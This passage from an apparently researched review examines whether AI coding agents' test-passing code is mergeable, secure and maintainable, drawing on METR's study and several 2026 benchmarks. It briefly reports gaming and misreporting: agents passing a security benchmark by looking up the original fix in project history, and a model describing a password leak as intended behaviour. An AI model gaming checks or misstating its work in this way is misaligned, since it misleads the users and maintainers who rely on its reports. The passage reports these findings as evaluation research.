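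An earlier, smaller study by METR (2025) shows what such faults look like in code. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's staff, not the maintainers, then reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing faults. The reviewers estimated that these four needed an average of 26 minutes' more work each, on tasks that had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

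One of the failures was in core functionality. Hypothesis generates test data for a given type of value, and users can register their own data source for a type. The issue was a request to support type aliases, which are alternative names for types. Claude's patch looked up the type behind the alias and generated data for that, ignoring any source the user had registered for the alias itself. The patch failed two of the developers' tests that happened to cover registered sources, and would have passed without them. The false pass in the Django flush task happened this way, and a better test would have caught it.

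*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed change to the data-validation library Pydantic that worked but altered a public format. A reviewer objected that this would break programs relying on the old format and suggested adding an optional parameter instead. He and colleagues point out that a functional test checks whether the new feature works, and that a separate compatibility test can check whether code written for the old format still runs.

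Quality is harder to test. For stdlib-js, Claude wrote a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. It passed all the developers' tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version, so no test that compares results could distinguish the two. But Claude's version was longer, checked its inputs redundantly, and counted characters itself although the library already had a function for that. It also handled a count of zero, two lines after a calculation that always gives at least one.

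The issue didn't include an instruction to use the existing counting function, but a contributor who knows the library would use it anyway, and a maintainer would expect that. Newcomers usually learn these shared, unstated standards when a maintainer sends back their patch.

Some refusals look petty to outsiders. In mustaphah's (2026) Hacker News thread, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged*, one reader had agreed with METR until he saw a patch refused over a comment in the code. In *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, an executive at the software company Azul, told LeadDev that good style comes down to the maintainer's opinion. The human baseline partly accounts for this, since a maintainer who is fussy about everyone's code will be fussy about the human patches too. It would not cover irritation specific to AI code, and METR concedes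 that reviewers may sometimes have guessed who wrote a patch.

### Turning review comments into tests

To study how much of a maintainer's judgement tests can capture, He and colleagues collected review comments from real projects, picked out demands that a program could verify, and built 303 repair tasks around them. Each task has one test for the repair and another for the reviewer's demand. In one task, a program must raise an error when asked to save an unsupported type of data, and the reviewer demands that the error message name the type. A message that doesn't name it passes the first test but fails the second.

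Before building the tasks, they discarded requests about naming and formatting, and those too vague to verify. Other tools can easily check formatting, but it often takes a reader to judge whether code is clear or duplicates something the project already has. Their benchmark therefore covers the part of review that is easiest to automate. Ritter drew a similar conclusion from the refusals in METR's study, which he took as a sign that the projects may have too few tests.

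Sometimes a test cannot be written until someone decides what the code should do. Another stdlib-js issue asked for a function that applies an operation to each element of a list. Claude's version returned the list afterwards, and the human version returned nothing. The issue did not specify what to return, the tests did not check the return value, and METR's reviewer could not say which version was right.

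### Would feedback close the gap?

METR does not claim that the models it tested were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after a first review, and the human patches in the baseline were already finished. A fairer comparison would measure how long people and agents take to produce a patch that is merged.

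The setting was artificial in other ways. Projects normally run *continuous integration*, a set of tests and style checks that starts automatically with each proposed change, but METR could not reproduce it for old versions of the code. An agent that saw the results of these checks might have corrected some faults before a person pointed them out. Because the issues were old, the maintainers may also have recognised human patches that their projects had already merged. If they judged those patches more generously as a result, the true baseline is below 68% and the normalised gap is smaller than METR reports.

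METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems, which is plausible given the prompt the agents received. METR took its patches from runs by Epoch AI, another research organisation. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists the prompt's contents: the issue, the repository, the available tools, the token budget (how much text the model may process) and an instruction not to modify the tests. The list includes nothing about the project's conventions, so the agents may not have tried to write mergeable code, although the prompt may have changed since those runs.

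Language models do not always meet a project's requirements, even when told about them. In METR's 2025 study, the prompt told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, but three of the four passing patches still had formatting or typing faults. In a study by He and colleagues, four newer models were given the reviewer's demand in writing. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional test, 221 (34%) violated that demand. The rate is probably lower in everyday work, because the study included only tasks in which a natural repair can violate the demand.

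Programmers in the Hacker News thread report mixed results from asking a model to revise working code. One asked a model to simplify 480 lines, got more than 600 back, and cut the code to under 230 by hand. Another says a fresh session shortened the code by about 60% when told it was needlessly complicated. A third writes small tests that fail whenever a pattern he dislikes appears, and finds that agents follow these better than written instructions.

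Feedback will probably close a good part of the gap, then, but somebody has to provide it. A maintainer usually discovers that an unwritten standard needs stating when she reads a patch that violates it, and the tests were supposed to save her from having to read that patch.

### Models released in 2026

Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects such gaps to close quickly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall does not last. At that pace, it would close in 10 to 20 months. This assumes that acceptance by maintainers improves as fast as the capabilities researchers usually measure, and METR's trend data were not enough to show whether it does.

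Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would merge. Tests and written grading criteria then replace the maintainer's review. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), the criteria separate blockers, such as wrong behaviour or edits beyond the scope of the task, from issues like style and readability that would not necessarily stop a merge.

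Tech Stackups' *FrontierCode* gives Claude Opus 4.8 the top score on the benchmark's Diamond subset, 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Opus 4.8 also passed the hidden tests on 85% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The gap between Opus 4.8's two scores reflects both harder problems and stricter grading, because the benchmarks use different tasks, so it can't be compared with METR's 24-point gap.

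## Working code that can be attacked

Users notice if a program gives wrong results, and maintainers notice if its code is muddled. Both can miss a security hole, because the program works as it should until somebody attacks it.

Suppose a program imports documents from a ZIP archive and saves each one in an uploads folder by adding the file's name to the folder's path. A tester imports files with names like report.txt, and each one arrives in the right place. An attacker names a file "../../start.sh", in which each ".." means "go up one folder". Unless the program checks the names, it will write the attacker's file outside the uploads folder, perhaps over a script that the server runs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions an importer with this flaw as an example of what functional tests don't catch.

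Functional tests sample the inputs a normal user might send, but a program is secure only if it withstands every input an attacker might choose. More tests of the same kind hardly help, and the rule of three doesn't apply, because an attacker deliberately looks for the rare input that does damage.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had to repair code that built an operating-system command from a user's input. The model's patch added a length check and renamed some variables, but still sent the input to the shell, the program that interprets commands. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. A static analysis tool, which needs no input, flagged the dangerous call.

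Sometimes even the right input would not help, because the test checks only the program's answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked an agent to write the Django function that checks a password. For accounts without a usable password, the secure version runs a dummy calculation so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately for these accounts. Its answers were correct, but an attacker who timed login attempts could find out which usernames exist.

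### How the Last Secure Code Benchmark works

Wu, Ge and colleagues started from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts modelled on flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each one, they removed the code that had contained the flaw and asked an agent to write it again. They did this at three sizes, for a total of 450 tasks: filling in one or more functions (a median of 94 lines), writing whole files (480), and rebuilding a larger part of the project (2,480).

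The specification describes what the code should do and does not mention security. An AI agent drafted it from the vulnerable code. A second agent and five security experts then removed anything that revealed the fix or required the vulnerability.

Two hidden test suites grade the result, a functional suite with a median of 11 tests and a security suite with a median of five. The security tests attack the running program and check what happens, for example whether the attack creates a file on the server. Tests that only search the code's text are easy to fool. In the collection that supplied most of the vulnerabilities, adding a single comment line made one security suite pass. Wu, Ge and colleagues therefore pasted each repair into the vulnerable code as comments and dropped any task whose security suite then passed.

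They ran six agents, each with one attempt per task and no internet access.

| Model | Passed functional suite | Passed both suites | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 410 (91.1%) | 113 (25.1%) | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 401 (89.1%) | 111 (24.7%) | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 402 (89.3%) | 99 (22.0%) | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 392 (87.1%) | 96 (21.3%) | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 331 (73.6%) | 81 (18.0%) | 24.5% |
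| Kimi-K3 | 411 (91.3%) | 74 (16.4%) | 18.0% |

The last column shows what share of the programs that passed the functional suite also passed the security suite. Across all six models, three in four working programs failed the security suite. Most of the authors work at Alibaba. Its model in the table, Qwen3.8-Max, helped write the tests and specifications but ranked in the middle.

Learning that a program passed the functional suite raises the probability that it withstands the attacks only slightly, from 22.8% to 24.5%. This follows by Bayes' rule from the functional pass rates, which were 93% among programs that passed the security suite and 85% among those that failed it. Even the small rise may come largely from programs that did not build or start and so failed both suites.

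That result partly follows from the design. Wu, Ge and colleagues accepted a functional suite only if it passed on the vulnerable code, so they deliberately kept suites that miss the security hole. They also favoured vulnerabilities with long repairs in large projects. The benchmark measures how often an agent, without any warning, leaves a hole that programmers once left in the same place. Because of these selection choices, it can't show how often functional tests catch security holes in general, or what share of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

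Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent model, but it passed both suites at all three sizes for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities (12%). Wu, Ge and colleagues conclude that success at one size rarely carries over to the other two. Their counts support this for Kimi-K3, since only 9 of its 74 secure programs belong to vulnerabilities it avoided at every size. But for Claude Fable 5 the figure is 54 of 113, or nearly half. If its successes had been independent, it would have avoided only two or three vulnerabilities at all three sizes, so it seems to have a real ability to prevent some kinds of attack.

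### Passing only the security suite

Wu, Ge and colleagues do not count a security pass as a success by itself, because a program that does nothing cannot be exploited. For example, an importer that rejects every archive will never write a file outside its folder. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that models trying to write secure code sometimes remove logic the task requires.

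A program can pass a security suite because it doesn't work. To exclude the crudest cases from the benchmark, Wu, Ge and colleagues submitted each project with the removed code still missing before they chose the final tasks. In eight of 762 tasks, this empty submission passed a suite, mostly because the service could not start and so no attack could succeed. They withdrew the affected scenarios. In the main runs, 40 programs still passed the security suite but failed the functional one, and the verdicts don't show whether those programs were well defended or too broken to attack.

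### Requirements that nobody stated

Some security holes depend on a choice that a careful programmer makes correctly out of habit. One task was to rewrite a service that attaches storage folders by running a system command. The specification gave the command but not how to run it. Four models passed the parts of the command as a list, so the operating system treated each folder name as plain data. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts into one line for the shell, so an attacker could run any second command by putting it after a semicolon in a folder name. All six programs passed the same 12 functional tests.

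Models did best on memory safety, which includes not reading past the end of a list, because the necessary check is part of the code being written. In this category, 44% of their working code was secure. In a task from the image library libheif, five of the six models wrote a loop that stops if a list is empty. In the successful run that Wu, Ge and colleagues describe in detail, nothing suggests that Qwen3.8-Max wrote the check to prevent an attack.

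The models almost never avoided security holes that depend on a policy, such as which files a server may read. LocalAI, a program that serves AI models, can fetch a model from an address that the user supplies. If the address begins with "file://", the server reads from its own disk. The developers fixed this by letting it read only from the models folder. None of the six models added that restriction, and attacks on their code read system files. For this kind of weakness, in which an outsider makes a server fetch something it shouldn't, 2.7% of the working code was secure.

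The rate was even lower, 0.8%, for code that could expose private information. One such task came from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The models had to restore a nine-line description of settings, including a password. All six followed the convention of the neighbouring settings, which the tool prints in its reports, so the password appeared in documents that users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that these settings appeared in the report and described this as the intended behaviour.

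Tests that enforce unstated details caused some false fails on SWE-bench Pro. These security tests also enforce unstated details, and whether that is fair depends on whether the user needs what they require. Hardly anyone wants a password in a published report, and a professional should know that without being told. The LocalAI case is less clear because the code doesn't show who will use it. Someone who runs the program only for herself on a private computer may not mind if it reads her files, but a company that offers it to strangers would.

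### Agreement with earlier benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues published the SusVibes benchmark in December 2025, and its current version has 186 tasks. They made the tasks from real security fixes in Python projects, removing the affected feature and asking agents to write it. Claude 4 Sonnet with the agent program SWE-agent produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8% of tasks, so 79% of its working code was insecure.

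Newer models write more code that works, but the security of their code has improved less. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports a March 2026 rerun in which GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% for function and 17.3% for security. If the security score counts only working code, as it does in SusVibes, about 28% of the model's working code was secure, close to the best rates on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings. It also had to correct for agents that passed by looking up the original fix in the project's history, which is not evidence of skill.

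Results on *BaxBench*, from February 2025, are less severe. Its 392 tasks combine 28 web applications with 14 programming frameworks, and the model writes each application from scratch. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the 28 applications in one framework. The model produced 26 working programs, 17 of which (65%) withstood every attack.

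The choice of tasks probably explains much of this difference. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested one smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on both kinds of task. On tasks like those in *BaxBench*, 55% of its working code was secure, compared with 23% on tasks made from real security repairs, as in SusVibes. Each repair task comes from a place where programmers had already made a mistake, and people and models seem to find the same places difficult. Across the benchmarks, a large share of working code is open to attack, but how large depends on how the tasks were chosen.

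### Asking for secure code

Wu, Ge and colleagues tested whether asking for security helps. With four of their models, they added one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Secure share of working code, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.7% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 24.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 24.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.5% | 27.1% |

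The share of programs that worked barely changed. For three of the models, then, much of the problem was that they did not apply what they knew, so the reminder is worth adding for anyone who uses such an agent. But even with it, about half of the best model's working code remained vulnerable, and it did little to prevent information leaks or stop servers from fetching forbidden addresses.

Farinha tested a more thorough version of the same idea in October 2026. A software tool selected security requirements for each *BaxBench* application from a general manual, without any information about the attacks that would follow, and Claude Opus 4.5 received them with the task. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 65% to 86%. However, the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

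The requirements led the model to write stricter code, some of which failed the functional tests. Of the six programs that stopped working, two contained ordinary errors. The other four rejected something the tests relied on, such as the five-character password "pass1". Farinha regards these four failures as faults in the tests, which is persuasive in the case of the password. But another program rejected login requests that contained an extra field, which could also lock out a real customer whose app sends one.

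Stating requirements may help, but these results do not show that it solves the problem. With 28 tasks, the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate improvement in the joint score. The rise from 65% to 86% is a comparison between different sets of working programs. Among the applications that the attacks could fully test under both conditions, four were insecure only without the requirements and none were insecure only with them, but this difference could be due to chance. Farinha also wrote the manual and the tool. When the prompt instead listed the specific weaknesses that the attacks would target, the model produced 23 programs that both worked and were secure, but users rarely have such a list.

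Even naming the weakness in the prompt may not be enough to get secure code. When Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet the exact class of weakness for each SusVibes task, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose only to 15.1%, from 11.8% with a general security reminder. Wang and colleagues likewise found that naming the class barely helped their model, but that describing concrete attack inputs and the safe response to them helped more. They suggest that the difficult step is getting from a class such as "path traversal" to a specific threat against the code at hand. For the importer, that threat would be a file name that begins with "../".

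Training can make models somewhat better at writing secure code. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B to anticipate security risks, write secure code and write security tests, then tested it on 78 SusVibes tasks involving classes of weakness absent from its training. Their most successful method for these tasks raised the share of tasks with working and secure code from 7.7% to 19.2%. More than half of that gain came from writing more code that worked, because the secure share of working code rose only from 38% to 50%. On 140 *BaxBench* tasks with unfamiliar weaknesses, another version of the training raised that share from 34% to 45%.

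The content of the training examples also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only on finished solutions that had passed both suites, it wrote more working code for tasks made from real repairs, but slightly less of it was secure. The model had apparently learned how to complete the features but not why the solutions were safe.

### What a security suite leaves open

Failed attacks can't show that a program has no vulnerabilities, just as passing tests can't show that it has no bugs. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, therefore treat the pass rate of such tests as an upper bound on security. Claude Fable 5's pass rate of 25.1% is also an upper bound, because the programs that passed withstood a handful of attacks aimed at one known vulnerability and may contain others that nobody tried to exploit.

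*BaxBench* runs between one and four security tests per application and covers 13 types of weakness. Farinha searched the generated programs for defences that no test examines. Of the 28 programs written with the requirements, 16 limited how many requests or resources a client could use, and five locked an account after repeated failed logins. None of the programs written without the requirements did either. These defences can make it harder for an attacker to guess passwords by the thousand, but they have no effect on the score.

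Security tests can also reject safe code if they accept only the developers' own solution, as some SWE-bench tests do. Zhao and colleagues had people read all the security tests in SusVibes and rewrite any that were this narrow.

A record of an agent's security work is also weak evidence that its code is secure. Wang and colleagues examined 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6-Sol to SusVibes tasks. Solutions were slightly less likely to pass the security suite if the agent had run any security test (a correlation of −0.19), perhaps because it tested more on harder tasks. They were more likely to pass if the code addressed the actual vulnerability (0.47). A user who sees "security checks completed" in the log would need to know which attacks the agent considered.

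A separate review may find more vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code that they had just written, and the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. This is encouraging, but the test included only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag safe code.

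## Whether code that passes today is harder to change later

Most programs change many times after their first release, so their owners also care how much work the next change will take. Software engineers call the ease of changing a program *maintainability*, and the extra work that a hasty change leaves for later *technical debt*. Tests of today's task can't measure either directly, because nobody knows yet what the later tasks will be.

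Researchers can inspect code for features that tend to make it hard to change, much as METR's maintainers did when they rejected patches for poor quality. They can also give somebody a new task in that code and see how well they do. The results of two 2026 benchmarks seem to conflict. In one, agents' code gets steadily messier as they extend it, while in the other, messy code is no harder than tidy code for the next agent to build on, provided all the earlier tests still pass.

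### Counting warnings

Static analysis is the easiest way to inspect code. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), five models wrote solutions to 4,442 Java tasks, and the static analysis tool SonarQube searched the solutions for problems. At least nine in ten of the problems were *code smells*, patterns such as unused code or tangled conditions that tend to make a program harder to change without making it wrong. The paper concludes that a model's test pass rate doesn't directly correlate with the quality of its code.

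| Model | Solutions that passed the tests | Problems per passing solution | Problems per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 2.11 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 2.04 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 1.77 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 1.89 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 1.45 | 32.5 |

The figures don't really support that conclusion. Models with higher pass rates had more problems per passing solution, with one exception, but fewer problems per thousand lines, with no exceptions. Both patterns are strong, and they point in opposite directions because the models that passed more tests also wrote much longer code, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing three times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B.

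The third column's name is also misleading, because the figure is the number of problems in all of a model's solutions, including those that failed, divided by an estimate of how many passed. The data therefore can't show whether passing programs are cleaner than failing ones by the same model.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracked the structure of agents' code over repeated changes. The benchmark has 36 problems, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and extends its existing program, with no memory of the earlier sessions.

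In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. It must then add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. An agent that assumed Python everywhere at the start will have a lot to rewrite.

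Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of untidiness. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To compute it, they use a standard count called *cyclomatic complexity*, which starts at one for each function and goes up by one for each decision, such as an "if" or a loop. Each function then gets a mass:

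mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions of 25 lines and complexity 4, and one function of 100 lines and complexity 20. Each small function has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so the ten together have 200. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, so erosion is 200 / 400, or 50%.

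Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 built a program that reads seven options from the command line. The program's main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth and last checkpoint, partly because the agent wrote nearly the same block of code for each option instead of sharing one helper. By the formula, the function's mass grew about 18-fold.

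For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects.

| Measure | Agents' programs | Human-maintained projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The comparison is rough, partly because a step for the agents is a whole set of new requirements, while a step for the projects is the gap between two sampled versions. Orlanski and colleagues also designed their patterns to catch wasteful code that agents write, so the patterns may miss bad habits that are more common among people. Still, only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program, which is hard to explain by the choice of patterns alone.

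The agents also had trouble getting the programs to work. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model passed all the checkpoints of any problem. The tests are strict, and some cover cases that the agent must infer from the requirements, so a few of the failures may be false. The core tests check only behaviour that the requirements state or show, and on those Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 67.3%.

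Across all models, the share of checkpoints where the core tests passed fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Untidy code could explain this decline, but so could harder requirements, and a single sequence of tasks can't separate the two.

### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SWE-Maintain, to separate them. It contains 100 sequences of three changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks of each sequence twice, once starting from code that contains the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once from code that contains the agent's own earlier changes, whether or not they were right.

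Both runs use the same agent, instructions and hidden tests, and each starts in a fresh session. Only the inherited code differs, so the difference in success measures how much inheriting the agent's code reduces success. Pan and colleagues also applied the developers' patches in order and confirmed that, after each patch, the code passes the tests for that task and all earlier ones. If an old test fails later, the fault is therefore in the agent's work, not the benchmark.

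Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when starting from their own code than when starting from the developers' code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task of each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, agents solved 1.8 points more in the own-code runs.

Pan and colleagues then counted a run as a success only if it passed the tests for the new task and for all earlier tasks. By that standard, the gap grew to 14.0 points. They also split the pairs by the condition of the code the agent had left for itself.

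| Later tasks | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference, all tests | Difference, new task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Agent's code fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Same, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

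In two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code already failed an earlier test before the new task began. These pairs account for the whole 14-point gap, but part of that is true by definition, since an old failure that nobody repairs still counts against the new run. The last column excludes the old tests, and about nine in ten of the lost new tasks there still came from code that was already failing an earlier test.

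An agent's mistake in one task can make it fail a later one. In one example, an agent had to add a function to unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, so that the library could read them from a string. The agent split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make another part of the library accept strings. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier method and failed again.

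Some inherited failures are less serious. About a quarter involved missing or mismatched names, so the code may have worked but not in the form the developers' tests expected. When Pan and colleagues looked only at code that ran but gave wrong results, the share of new tasks that agents solved was still 4.4 points lower.

If the inherited code passed every earlier test and didn't already solve the new task, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers', with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This gain came from breaking old behaviour less often, not from solving more new tasks. On the new task alone, they did 1.1 points worse from their own code, and the interval includes a disadvantage of 3.8 points. Pan and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they conclude that such code is as good a starting point as the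 developers' own.

### What the accumulated tests add

A *regression test* is a test from earlier work that programmers run again after each change. The pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench Verified are an example. SWE-Maintain gives some idea of how much such tests show about later work.

Averaged over the ten combinations of system and model, agents working on their own code passed the new task's tests about 40% of the time, but passed all the accumulated tests only 19.6% of the time. So about half the time that the new task's tests passed, an earlier test failed. Similarly, in *SlopCodeBench*, GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at nearly half of these it failed a test from an earlier checkpoint.

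Passing the current task's tests is therefore weak evidence that the program is ready for the next task. Passing all the accumulated tests is much stronger evidence. After passing them all, agents completed the next task with every test passing 57% of the time, compared with 2% when an earlier test was failing.

Part of that 55-point difference comes from how hard the sequences were. Agents tend to leave clean code behind on easier sequences, and they did 31 points better on those sequences even when they started from the developers' code. That leaves about 24 points for the condition of the inherited code, including old failures that carried over.

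These figures also depend on how the experiment treated failed work. The agents never saw the hidden tests, and their changes were carried into the next task even when those tests failed. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. A project that runs all its tests after each change and rejects any patch that fails would mostly match the table's last two rows. Better agents would also leave fewer failures behind, since the systems in this study solved at most 53% of the first tasks.

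But regression tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. In another sequence, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the xrange function. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the part that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later commits added code that used the old name, and 8 of 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the people who wrote the later code were working from the developers' version. Even so, two rounds of tests hadn't revealed that the agent had fixed only part of the problem.

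### Whether the two experiments conflict

*SlopCodeBench* mainly measures how the code looks, while SWE-Maintain measures how the next task goes. Their results would conflict only if untidy code made agents fail more often, but *SlopCodeBench* found almost no correlation (−0.018) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint.

Erosion correlated weakly (0.167) with the cost of the next checkpoint. Program length was a much better predictor (0.502), and programs grow as they gain features even if they are tidy. In SWE-Maintain, when agents solved a task from both starting points, they typically processed only about 3% more text when working on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

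Orlanski and colleagues also tried to make the code tidier by telling agents to avoid habits such as heavy nesting and pointless wrappers. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 29 to 18, and the cost of each checkpoint rose by 11%. If erosion made later checkpoints hard, reducing it should have helped the model pass more of them. The instructions may have distracted the model from the task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of erosion, but it gives no support to the idea that tidier code helps agents over a few steps.

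SWE-Maintain was unlikely to detect harm from untidy code. Its typical project has 1,744 lines, and the developers' typical patch changes 17. If the agents' patches were similar in length, an agent had written only about 2% of the surrounding code by the third task, and people had written the rest. In *SlopCodeBench*, by contrast, the agent wrote the whole program over as many as eight checkpoints. Neither benchmark tests what happens after fifty changes.

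Pan and colleagues also looked for features of the agents' changes that predicted later failure, such as length or complexity, and found none. But they had only 36 cases in which an agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code and failed when it started from its own clean code, so they could easily have missed a real effect. In the opposite cases, where the agent succeeded only from its own code, its earlier change tended to be simpler. They treat this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that structure matters to some extent.

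Agents' code becomes untidier as they extend it, but over a few steps, behaviour that was already broken is a more serious problem for the next agent than untidiness. This may not be true for people, because a person may need an hour to understand a 240-line function that an agent can read in seconds.

### People who inherit the code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran a controlled trial in which nearly all participants were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without one. Only solutions that passed the feature's tests went on to the second phase, so the trial measures how maintainable code is once it has passed. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended a randomly assigned solution without AI help.

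Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The times varied so much that the 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The finished code was of nearly the same quality, with averages of 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that goes down for each code smell. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

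People who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 22 of 40 cases, compared with 11 of 35 in the other group. They also removed such functions more often. These differences had no clear effect on how long the work took.

The trial found no sign of harm, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but had only 75, enough to reliably detect only large differences. Many participants also took breaks and had to estimate their working time afterwards. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase handed in a valid solution, and bad code might have driven some of the others away. If so, it doesn't seem to have affected one group more than the other, since 40 people finished with AI-assisted code and 35 with code written without AI, from almost equal numbers of starting solutions.

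Borg and colleagues also describe a less reassuring study by He and others (not the team behind *SWE-Gate*), which followed 806 GitHub projects after they adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Developers added code faster, but static analysis warnings and code complexity also rose substantially. The researchers conclude that the early gains in speed tend to give way to a maintenance burden. However, warnings and complexity again measure structure, which in *SlopCodeBench* was a weak predictor of whether the next change would succeed.

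Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, when most participants with an assistant used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. None of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer had therefore worked on the code piece by piece before the second group inherited it. Agents now write many patches without a developer working on them in this way.

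## A computer-checked proof and the statement it proves

Proof checking is the strongest kind of automated check, because a formal proof covers every case of its statement. Mathematicians now use proof checkers on research results from AI systems, including proofs too long for anyone to read. Their disagreements about these results are often about what exactly the computer checked.

### How Lean checks a proof

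Lean is a *proof assistant*, a system in which people or AI models write mathematics in a programming language so that a computer can check it. According to Broekhoff (2025), Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first needs a *definition*: a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) is even if n = k + k for some natural number k. The *formal statement* is that for all natural numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. In the *proof*, she takes natural numbers k and m with a = k + k and b = m + m, and shows that a + b = (k + m) + (k + m), so a + b is even by the definition.

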